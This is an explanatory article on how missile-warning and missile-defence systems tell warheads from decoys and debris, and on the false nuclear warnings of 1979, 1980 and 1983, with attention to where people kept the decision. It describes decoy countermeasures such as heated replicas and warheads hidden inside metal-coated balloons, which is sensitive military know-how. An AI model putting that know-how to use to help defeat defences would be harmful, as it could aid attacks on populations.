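# Machine classification of space objects and incoming missiles, and why people kept the decision

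## What warning and missile-defence systems have to decide

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and computers that watches for ballistic missiles and reports an attack to military commanders. A missile-defence system adds interceptors, which are rockets that try to destroy what the sensors have found. Both depend on classification, which means deciding whether a heat source is a missile's exhaust or something else, whether an object is a warhead or a piece of scrap, and whether a satellite is working or dead. Computers have done much of this sorting for decades, but armed forces have made different choices about whether computers may also act on the result. People have kept the decision about whether a nuclear attack is under way, while an interceptor picks its own target in the last seconds of its flight.

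American work on the problem sped up in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. As Ingwersen and Lemnios recount in *Radars for Ballistic Missile Defense Research* (2000), the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency early the next year, and the agency's main programme, DEFENDER, worked on finding the warhead among the objects that fly with it, which looked like the hardest part of stopping a missile. The re-entry vehicle (RV) is the part of the missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. A decoy is an object that the attacker releases so that the defence will mistake it for an RV. Debris is whatever comes along unintentionally, such as spent stages, bolts and fragments of fuel. Discrimination means deciding which tracked objects are RVs.

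### From launch to impact

An ICBM fired from North Korea at Boston would cover about 11,000 kilometres in some 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, uses this case to examine whether the United States could stop such a missile.

A missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, the boost phase, and leave a bright, hot plume. (North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 probably burns for only about 170 seconds.) Infrared satellites detect the heat, and notice of the launch reaches the ground within a minute. The satellites supply a rough launch point, limited information about the missile's course and the plume's infrared signature. The warning system compares that signature with those from earlier launches. At this stage the missile is a single large object, so the system does not have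 to pick it out from others. *Countermeasures* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists' technical critique of the missile defence that the United States was then planning, points out that early-warning satellites can see neither the missile nor its warheads once the engines stop.

The midcourse phase follows and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead separates from the last stage and drifts in a cloud with that stage, the modules that steered and released the payload, insulation, scraps of unburned fuel and any decoys the attacker packed. Ground radars take over. Large ultra-high-frequency radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland track the cloud and predict its path, and radars with shorter wavelengths are used to try to identify the objects in it. One of these, the floating Sea-Based X-band Radar, must be in position beforehand, and its field of view is too narrow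 to cover several missiles at once.

The detail a radar can measure depends partly on its bandwidth, the span of frequencies it transmits. A wider bandwidth lets it separate echoes from points closer together in range. *Wideband Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Range-Doppler Imaging of Satellites* (Camp, Mayhan and O'Donnell, 2000) describes the first powerful long-range wideband radar, which Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought into service on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific in 1970. Its bandwidth of 512 megahertz gave it a range resolution of half a metre. At that resolution, the nose, joints and base of a warhead can return separate echoes, and the distance between the nose and base echoes gives the warhead's length. If the object also turns, some parts move towards the radar while others move away. The resulting frequency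 shifts separate the echoes in a second direction, which produces a two-dimensional image. Small wobbles can also provide clues to the object's mass and how it is distributed.

The interceptor carries its own sensor. In the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system deployed to protect the continental United States against ICBMs, a rocket releases a 1.4-metre-long kill vehicle that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The vehicle's infrared sensor measures heat from the objects ahead. They appear as points about a minute before impact, and the sensor cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

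The terminal phase begins when the objects re-enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and it lasts less than a minute. In that time, radars can measure how sharply each object slows down and observe the trail of ionised air behind it.

### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

In space, gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally and there is no air to slow the light ones more, so a balloon released beside a warhead stays on the warhead's path throughout midcourse. Mass would distinguish them, but no sensor measures it directly, as Weiner and Rocklin note in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). The defence has to identify the warhead from each object's size, shape, spin, wobble, temperature, infrared brightness and radar cross section (the strength of its radar reflection, expressed as an equivalent area).

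An attacker can alter all of these. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, reshaping a warhead can change its radar cross section at X-band wavelengths by several orders of magnitude, and a different surface coating can change its infrared signature more than tenfold. The infrared energy an object emits depends on its temperature, its area and how readily its surface radiates, so a lightweight replica with a small heater inside can pass for a warhead. The attacker can also make each decoy slightly different, so that the warhead isn't the only object that differs from the rest.

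A disguised warhead is even harder to counter. The attacker encloses it in a metal-coated balloon and releases it among many empty ones. Radar waves cannot pass through the metal, and heaters or surface coatings control the balloons' temperatures. Specialists call this anti-simulation because the warhead imitates the decoy. It causes problems for any classifier that works from a description of a bare warhead, since the real warhead no longer fits that description and the attacker can add a decoy that does.

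This argument rests on physics, and there is less evidence about what particular countries can do. The American Physical Society's panel, one of whose chairs also works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, grants that North Korea has not made its methods public or demonstrated such countermeasures on a long-range missile. The panel relies on a 1999 American intelligence assessment that new missile states would probably have simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested ICBMs. The difficulty of midcourse discrimination is less controversial. In its explainer *How It Works*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts it among the most important and difficult parts of a long-range intercept.

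Air changes the picture. How sharply drag slows a falling object depends on its ballistic coefficient,

β = W / (C_D × A),

where W is the object's weight, A its cross-sectional area and C_D a drag coefficient that depends largely on its shape. At a given altitude and speed, the deceleration from drag is inversely proportional to β. A decoy with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its weight therefore slows a hundred times as sharply, and it falls behind. Belfadel and Macwan (2022), in *Ballistic missile tracking in the presence of decoys using space base IR sensors*, build a method on this difference, using the velocities that infrared satellites observe to separate RVs from decoys in the terminal phase.

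The difference may appear too late to use. The panel estimated that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. By then, an interceptor built to strike above the atmosphere may have missed its chance. If the target is far from the interceptor base, the defence has to launch before any slowing can be detected.

Drag can also mislead, though a decoy needs some weight to match a warhead's deceleration. Because β is a ratio, a small, dense object can have the same β as a much larger warhead. Ingwersen and Lemnios describe re-entry decoys that match both the radar cross section and the deceleration of a warhead down to low altitude. The DEFENDER researchers hoped to identify such decoys by their wakes. When two bodies slow at the same rate, the heavier one loses more energy to the air, so its ionised trail should reveal its greater mass.

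### Two ways to be wrong

Computers process the cloud of objects in steps. Detection means deciding whether a measurement contains an object or only noise. Tracking joins successive detections into a path and projects it forward. Classification sorts the tracked objects into kinds, often starting with a coarse filter that removes objects that look nothing like a warhead. Discrimination is classification with only two classes, "reentry vehicle (RV)" and "not an RV".

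Detection is much better understood than the rejection of decoys. Engineers know the statistics of radar noise well enough that they often demand, and get, a false-alarm probability of one in a hundred million or lower. Weiner and Rocklin would not expect error rates anywhere near that low in rejecting decoys. The relationship between what an object is and what a sensor records of it is less certain and less repeatable, and the attacker is trying to obscure it.

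Discrimination can produce two kinds of error: leakage, the share of RVs that the defence wrongly classes as harmless, and false alarms, harmless objects that it classes as RVs. Weiner and Rocklin model the choice as a score, higher for objects that look more like RVs, with a threshold above which the defence shoots. Lowering the threshold lets fewer RVs through but uses more interceptors on decoys, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the defence needs measurements that better separate RVs from harmless objects. Engineers express this separation as the k factor. Better sensors help only up to a point, because the characteristics of good decoys overlap with those of RVs even when the sensor measures them without error.

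Leakage is the more serious error because a nuclear warhead gets through, but false alarms can have the same result by using up the interceptors. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of two warheads among 500 decoys facing 250 interceptors. If the defence cannot tell warheads from decoys, its chance of stopping a given warhead is below 50 per cent, and of stopping both, below 25 per cent. GMD had 44 interceptors in early 2025, enough for about ten objects if it fires four or five at every object it cannot rule out as a warhead, as the American Physical Society expects.

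### Attack, target, response

People or machines have to make three decisions: whether an attack is happening, which object is the warhead, and whether to respond, either by firing interceptors or by retaliating. The second decision is called discrimination. Discussions of "automated missile defence" often treat all three as one.

A warning system can miss a launch, or it can give a false warning by reporting a missile attack when there is none. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate's Armed Services Committee that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals. In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another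 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Duty officers handled the first stage. If the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have brought in the President.

To limit false warnings, the system relied on dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor using different physics should confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, and radars detect a solid body in flight. A natural heat source that resembles a missile's plume is unlikely also to produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path. The senators called the rule "fundamental and critical" to the design and described it as a cross-check on ambiguous data, which people then evaluated. The check takes time because radars detect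 an ICBM several minutes after the satellites do, in a flight of about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines can arrive sooner. The rule alone also does not protect against faults in the computers and circuits that carry the results to commanders, where the false alerts of June 1980 arose.

Responding to an attack was a separate decision from assessing it. A duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft on an early indication, to give the bombers a chance of surviving, but sending them to attack took many more steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. None objected to keeping the two tasks separate, since both would come at a moment of extreme pressure and involve different considerations. The senators recommended the separation, though they admitted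 it had received little or no formal study.

### How much the machine may do

Software can have more or less autonomy in each of these decisions. An advisory system reports a classification or recommends a step but cannot act on it. The American warning system of 1980 was advisory. Its computers processed and displayed the data, and according to the senators, only trained personnel could direct any action in response.

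A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the Patriot air-defence battery's automatic mode, for example, the computer engages a target unless the operator intervenes in time.

A system is autonomous if no person approves each action or could stop it in time. GMD's kill vehicle is autonomous in this sense during its final approach. Its onboard computer compares infrared readings with a stored description of the expected warhead, adds any data it receives over a limited link from the ground, chooses an object and steers into its path. The collision comes about a minute after the vehicle's sensor first detects the objects, so a person would have little chance to review that choice.

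These labels describe individual decisions better than whole weapons. Early-warning satellites and radars serve both warning and defence, so one launch from North Korea would require several decisions at once. If warning still worked as it did in 1980, software would advise on whether the launch was an attack, and national leaders would decide whether to retaliate. The kill vehicle would choose by itself which object to hit. Discrimination on the ground falls between advising people and acting without them. The fire-control centres use its result to choose where to send interceptors, and the result is then sent up to the kill vehicle, which can act on it without human involvement.

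## How good discrimination has to be: a Lincoln Laboratory analysis

In 1976 analysts at Lincoln Laboratory began working out how well a defence has to tell warheads from decoys, and what it can do if it falls short. Weiner and Rocklin published the results in 1994. The requirement depends partly on what the defence is protecting. A defence of a city must let very few warheads through, which usually takes two or more layers, each thinning out the attack. A country can tolerate losing some of its missile silos, so a defence of silos may let more warheads through, but it has to be cheap.

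### One score and one threshold

Weiner and Rocklin give each object a score that combines everything the sensors record about it. Scores vary among warheads (strictly, the RVs that carry them) and among decoys. They draw each group's scores as a bell curve, or normal distribution, and give both curves the same width. The k factor is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curves. If k is zero, the curves coincide and the defence can only guess which objects are warheads.

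Put the average decoy at 0 and the average warhead at k, and suppose the defence shoots at everything that scores above a threshold t. The error rates are then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

leakage = Φ(t − k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Weiner and Rocklin's model can be applied directly to an attack of ten warheads and 100 decoys, though this is not one of their own cases. If the defence accepts a leakage of 1 per cent, the threshold has to be k − 2.33, because a standard bell curve has 1 per cent of its area below −2.33. When k is 3, the threshold is 0.67, and a quarter of the decoys score higher. The last column of the table instead gives the leakage if the defence has only 20 interceptors, fires one at each object it engages and never misses.

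| k | Threshold for 1% leakage | Decoys shot at, of 100 | All objects shot at | Leakage with 20 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | 63 | 73 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 25 | 35 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5 | 15 | 0.3% |

With 20 interceptors and k = 2, the defence has to raise its threshold so far that it ignores two of the ten warheads. At k = 4, it has interceptors to spare and can lower the threshold. Real interceptors miss, so a defence fires several at each object. On that basis, GMD has enough interceptors for only about ten objects, fewer than the 15 in the bottom row. Even with a leakage of 1 per cent, there is an almost one in ten chance that the defence ignores at least one of ten warheads.

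A separate calculation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, also showed that the defence's performance depended steeply on k. In *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense*, Cunningham (1989) considered four warheads heading for one hardened target, each in a cluster of 100 objects. The defence ranked the objects in each cluster by score and fired first at those most likely to be warheads. With k at 3, it needed an average of 11 interceptors to give the target a 70 per cent chance of surviving if it had two chances to check the results and fire again, and 28 if it had none. With k at 2, it did poorly even with many tens of interceptors per target. Cunningham found that the quality of discrimination mattered more than anything else in the problem.

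The Army Science Board (1989), which advised the US Army, gave rough midcourse goals for the first phase of the Strategic Defense System, the missile defence planned under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The system should identify more than 75 per cent of RVs, and the harmless objects it mistook for RVs should number less than a quarter of the real RVs. The Board thought an all-out Soviet attack might contain 10,000 RVs and a million decoys and other aids. In the bell-curve model, meeting the goals against such an attack requires a k of about 3.5.

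### The attacker chooses the mix

The table takes the attack as given, but an attacker who knows something about the defence will choose the attack that suits it worst. Weiner and Rocklin therefore treat the problem as a game with three moves. The defence first builds a number of interceptors, I, and sensors good enough for some k. The attacker then decides how many warheads, M, and decoys, N, to put on its missiles. Finally, with the attack on its way, the defence sets the threshold. In symbols, the leakage that the defence must plan for is

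L*(I, k) = max over M and N of [ min over t of L(M, N, I, k, t) ].

The inner part gives the defence's best result against a particular attack, and the outer part selects the attack that makes this result worst for the defence. Weiner and Rocklin assume that the attacker knows the number of interceptors and may know k, but cannot know the threshold because the defence has not yet set it.

Decoys cost the attacker something because a missile can lift only so much. If R decoys weigh as much as one warhead, the choice has to satisfy

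M + N / R = M₀,

where M₀ is the number of warheads the missiles could carry without decoys. Heavy decoys can match warheads closely, which makes k small, but few of them fit in place of each warhead. Light decoys fit in large numbers and tend to match badly. An attack with no decoys needs no discrimination, and an attack with no warheads needs no defence, so the hardest case for the sensors lies somewhere between.

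In one of Weiner and Rocklin's examples, the attacker can carry ten warheads and can replace any of them with ten decoys. The defence has a k of 3 and interceptors that never miss. If it has eight interceptors, the attacker should carry no decoys, because two of the ten warheads are certain to get through. If it has ten or twelve, the attacker should replace some warheads with decoys. As the number of interceptors increases, the attacker should use a larger share of decoys but can expect to do less damage.

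The two-layer example is closer to a real design. It has one midcourse interceptor for every warhead the attacker could carry, and a tenth as many interceptors for a second attempt near the end of the flight. Each interceptor fails 5 per cent of the time, and the attacker can again replace one warhead with ten decoys. With a k of 2.56 in the first layer and 4.0 in the second, the attacker does best by replacing 18 per cent of its warheads. A force able to carry 100 would fly 82 warheads and 180 decoys, and leakage through both layers would be 1 per cent. If the defence has more than about 1.6 midcourse interceptors per warhead, the best attack switches abruptly to one with no decoys, because ten decoys help the attacker less than the warhead they replace.

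Above a certain k, decoys no longer help the attacker, and raising k further doesn't help the defence. Below that point, the defence can make up for poor discrimination with more interceptors, but the number needed rises quickly as k falls. Against one warhead and ten decoys, with a leakage of 10 per cent, the model gives an average of 1.3 shots when k is 3 and about seven when k is 1.

### A second look

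Two layers that each let through 10 per cent of warheads let through only 1 per cent together, provided that their errors are independent. A second sensor within one layer helps in a different way, by raising k. If the two sensors' errors are independent, their k factors combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

k = √(k₁² + k₂²).

Two sensors, each with a k of 3, therefore act like one with a k of 4.2. In the ten-warhead example, the second sensor cuts the number of decoys shot at from 25 to about three. A weak second sensor, with a k of 1, cuts it only to 20.

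Weak sensors can also screen objects for a precise sensor. A precise sensor may have time to examine only a few objects, and an attacker can exploit that limit with large numbers of cheap decoys. Weiner and Rocklin used a crude sensor to sort the objects first, with two thresholds. It classed objects scoring above the upper threshold as warheads and those below the lower one as decoys, leaving the rest for the precise sensor. They tried a crude sensor with a k of 1 and a precise one with a k of 3 that could handle only three of 11 objects. When interceptors were scarce, the two sensors together did far better than either alone.

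What the first layer passes on to the second also matters. If it passes on nothing, both layers need a fairly high k. Passing on measurements of only the objects it has classed as warheads works almost as well as passing on everything and requires much less communication.

All these gains shrink if the layers make the same errors. A disguise that fools the first sensor may also fool the second, and two layers that each leak 10 per cent could then still let through close to 10 per cent. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) treats misclassification as a common-mode failure, one that affects every shot at a target. A defence that mistakes a warhead for a decoy never fires at it, however many interceptors it has.

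The American requirement at the time was 95 per cent confidence of destroying 95 per cent of an attack, with four interceptors fired at each target. Wilkening, a Stanford researcher, calculates that for 20 warheads this is equivalent to a 67 per cent chance that none gets through, which means each warhead can have about a 2 per cent chance of getting through. Four independent shots, each 80 per cent likely to succeed, would all miss only 0.16 per cent of the time. The combined chance of failures that extra shots cannot fix, including misclassification, missed detections, lost tracks and broken communications, must therefore stay slightly below 2 per cent.

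### The overlap between the objects

How much a better sensor can help depends on how far the scores spread because the objects themselves vary, and how far because of the sensor's own error. If the two are independent, their squares add, so that

σ² = σ²(objects) + σ²(sensor),

and k is the distance between the averages divided by σ. Suppose a perfect sensor would give a k of 3. A real sensor whose error equals the objects' own spread gives 2.1, and the defence in the example shoots at 58 of the 100 decoys. Halving the sensor's error brings that down to 36, and halving it again to 28. A perfect sensor would still leave 25.

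Cost can keep the defence well short of the limit. According to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), the United States chose S-band for its Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska because it was cheaper than X-band, which uses shorter wavelengths. X-band could have given about three times finer range resolution.

A better classifier faces the same limit, which statisticians call the Bayes error rate. It is the lowest error that any method can reach when the classes overlap in the measurements. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) warns that developers who do not know this rate may search for an accuracy that no classifier can achieve. For equal numbers of warheads and decoys with a k of 3, the rate is 6.7 per cent. More training data or a better algorithm can reduce a poor classifier's error to that figure but not below it. Only measurements in which the objects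 overlap less can lower the rate itself.

The opponent can tighten this limit by bringing the averages closer together or making the objects more varied. Halving the distance between the averages, or doubling the spread, reduces k from 4 to 2, and the defence in the example then has to shoot at 63 decoys instead of five. Machine-learning researchers now use the same principle to protect data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes altering a dataset to raise its Bayes error, which limits how well any model can learn from it.

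How easily a real opponent could do this is less certain. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), an unclassified summary by a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded that an attacker with enough time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defence could not handle at any reasonable extra cost. It also said that much remained to be learned about how feasible countermeasures were in practice. The Army Science Board thought American planners might be overrating Soviet decoys, since the Americans' own limited attempts to make decoys had proved expensive and difficult. The Board also expected that defeating several kinds of measurement at once would be much harder for an attacker than defeating any one of them.

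### What the model leaves out

The single score is a smaller simplification than it looks. Weiner and Rocklin prove that any number of measurements can be boiled down to one without loss. For each combination of readings z, the defence computes the likelihood ratio

Λ(z) = g_R(z) / g_D(z),

where g_R and g_D are the probabilities that a warhead and a decoy would produce those readings, and it shoots at objects whose ratio is high enough. This works even if the attack contains several types of decoy.

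But the defence has to know g_R and g_D. Weiner and Rocklin choose values of k to explore their effects, and report none measured on real decoys. In 1989 the Army Science Board wrote that the United States had no infrared data on Soviet RVs in flight, and that nearly all its infrared experiments on test objects had given results it could not explain with its models. Wilkening adds that a defence unsure of what a warhead looks like may have to set its threshold very low, which lets in more decoys.

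Flight tests have not filled the gap. In one early test the defence relied on detailed prior knowledge of how every object would look, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys and Discrimination In Test IFT-8* (2002). The group's *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019) counts 18 GMD intercept tests up to 2018, none with realistic decoys. The group is a long-standing critic of the programme, but JASON, which had access to classified material, also found that tests often did not challenge the system's ability to discriminate. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, by the Pentagon's own test office, DOT&E, says GMD has demonstrated an ability to stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures".

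The bell curves are also a convenience, a common assumption that Cunningham says is made "for lack of a better one". The Army Science Board accepted the k factor as an "entry level concept" but warned against designing sensors around it, because an attacker can change the shape of the distributions as well as the distance between them. The Board doubted that anyone would ever solve discrimination permanently, and expected its effectiveness to remain a matter of judgement.

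Another risk is that all the warheads use the same disguise. If it works, the defence may overlook all of them together, even if its leakage averages 1 per cent, or one warhead in a hundred.

The model includes no human operators. The defence sets a threshold and fires at any object above it. An operator could improve on the best threshold only by knowing something the sensors had not recorded, because the overlap in the measurements limits human judgement as much as software. Weiner and Rocklin also assume that an attack is already under way. Deciding whether there is one is a different problem, and real attacks are so rare that the false-alarm rates in these examples would make a warning system useless.

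## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American warning system gave several false warnings in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet system gave a well-known one in 1983. In some cases a sensor had detected something real, and the software misidentified it or miscalculated where it was going. In others there was nothing to detect, and the fault lay in the computers and circuits behind the sensors, so a better classifier would not have helped.

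### A rocket body off Oregon

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center called William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In a memo from the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left.

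The duty officer at the Pentagon considered a more urgent call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the Defense Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Odom thought the rules required it, but the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom could have put the President on the line at once, but he thought the data too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

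It took much longer to find out why the old radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had produced the warning. Two days later Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no evidence of a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit might have caused the track, but further investigation had made that look less likely, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, however, Hart and Goldwater named a rocket body in low orbit, close to re-entry, as the cause, without explaining what had settled the matter. If they were right, the radar tracked a real object and the software misclassified it.

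A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track, also with "high confidence". The track was accurate, but it too was of an object falling from orbit. NORAD's confidence seems to have referred to how well the sensor was working, which gives little indication of whether the object was a missile.

### The ladder of conferences

The call that Odom joined was a threat assessment conference, the second of three steps. The first step, a missile display conference, linked duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A threat assessment conference also set off the first measures to protect the forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. The third step, a missile attack conference, would have included the President.

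Hart and Goldwater's figures show how few reports went beyond the first step.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven routine conferences a day and evaluated a possible threat about once every four days. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, adds a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980 to the four that the senators counted. But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the incident below that level. The senators' count is better supported.

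All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a sensor's detection of something physical or a change to the sensors. The senators treated faults in computers and communications as a separate problem. NORAD estimated that these systems sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such errors before June 1980. The figures therefore give a good idea of how often sensors picked up something that people had to explain, but almost no idea of how often the computers and communications failed.

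Real missiles prompted the threat assessment conference of March 1980. The Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the computers calculated where each might land. For one of them, the threat fan, or range of possible impact points, covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and that the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war started to roll as the conference began. Five minutes later the officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and closed the conference. The software had correctly recognised missiles, but its early estimate of where one would land was too wide to rule out North America. Odom thought the officers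 might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's working displays. The U.S. Space Force's *721st msg* traces it to a test of new warning software, which was meant to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

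Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it appeared.

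Some forces had moved by then. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, with neither the President nor the Defense Secretary aboard the command post. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces put on higher alert. Later accounts disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that both forces were on full alert. Brown's version is stronger because he wrote within weeks and had access to the records, but he also wanted to reassure the President and supplied points to use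 with Congress and the press.

Sources conflict more sharply over what NORAD itself concluded. According to a National Security Archive headline introducing more recently declassified records, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway", with 1,400 missiles on the screens. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes but reports the opposite conclusion, that no strategic attack was under way. Brown's timing is also hard to reconcile with the headline, as is NORAD officers' statement to Senator Hart that December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. If the headline is right, the command responsible for judging attacks endorsed a false one after other command posts had begun to doubt it, and Brown's report to the President left that out. The other accounts make this doubtful, though none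 comes from a disinterested witness.

NORAD's investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault in the machine that generated the messages. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive's documents, NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and had been refused for lack of money.

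Programmers had written the scenario to look like a mass attack, so a classifier that labelled it one would have been correct about the data it was given. Examining that data more closely would not have revealed the error. Officers discovered it by comparing the display with direct reports from the satellites and radars.

### A chip that wrote twos

The false warnings of June 1980 came from the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would appear. A 46-cent integrated circuit failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so the command posts received different numbers at different times.

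The fault had already appeared on 28 May, according to Captain Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper. SAC and the alternate command centre each displayed missiles, while NORAD and the Pentagon displayed none. NORAD began an analysis.

At about 2.26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews switched off their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's display showed land-based missiles on their way, and later the Pentagon's showed missiles launched from submarines.

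The officers had good evidence that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Hart and Goldwater, relying on interviews with Air Force staff, report that every command post reached this conclusion within minutes. Ending the incident took far longer. In Budura's chronology, the Pentagon convened its first conference 14 minutes after SAC's display showed the missiles. NORAD then judged the information false, but ten minutes after convening the first conference, the Pentagon moved up to a threat assessment conference. Its duty officer called this second conference to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat.

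In response to that conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The President's airborne command post also taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false report, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Two minutes later, SAC again sent crews to start their engines, while the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD reported after three and a half minutes that there was no attack, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for ten more minutes.

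Investigators blamed the chip after several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins, but they were not certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter added an exclamation mark to the sentence.

### The repairs

GAO distinguished false warnings that could recur from those that NORAD could prevent. Sensors might still misreport launches, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. The failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, and NORAD focused its repairs on them.

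NORAD built a separate $16 million facility in Colorado Springs to keep test data away from the live system. Programmers could develop and stress-test software there on a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain computers.

After June, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines and sent ordinary test messages instead. It added software that followed each message through the system and checked that it came out unchanged. A new display let NORAD's staff see for the first time what they were sending to other command posts. NORAD's commander also took over the release of all outgoing warnings.

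SAC also changed its instructions. Previously, its duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, he would usually first compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. Budura describes a stricter rule in which SAC would wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for direct data from the satellites or radars.

These repairs changed how data moved and when people acted on them, but did little to improve the software's ability to recognise objects. The main improvement in recognition came from replacing the Mount Hebo radar with a newer one in California, a change the Air Force had planned before June. An older weakness remained. According to GAO, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were too slow for its work, so it tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit with less accurate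 methods than it had intended. A falling rocket body is easier to recognise if its orbit is well known. The slow computers may therefore have made mistakes like the one at Mount Hebo more likely, though GAO does not make that connection.

### The Soviet satellite warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the warning is that sunlight reflected from high clouds resembled the heat of rocket exhausts.

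If that explanation is right, this was the same kind of classification error as Mount Hebo's. The satellites recorded real radiation, and the software assigned it to the wrong cause. The warning was also harder for the person on duty to judge than the one in June 1980, because a report of five launches from working satellites could be true, while random twos on a screen look like a fault.

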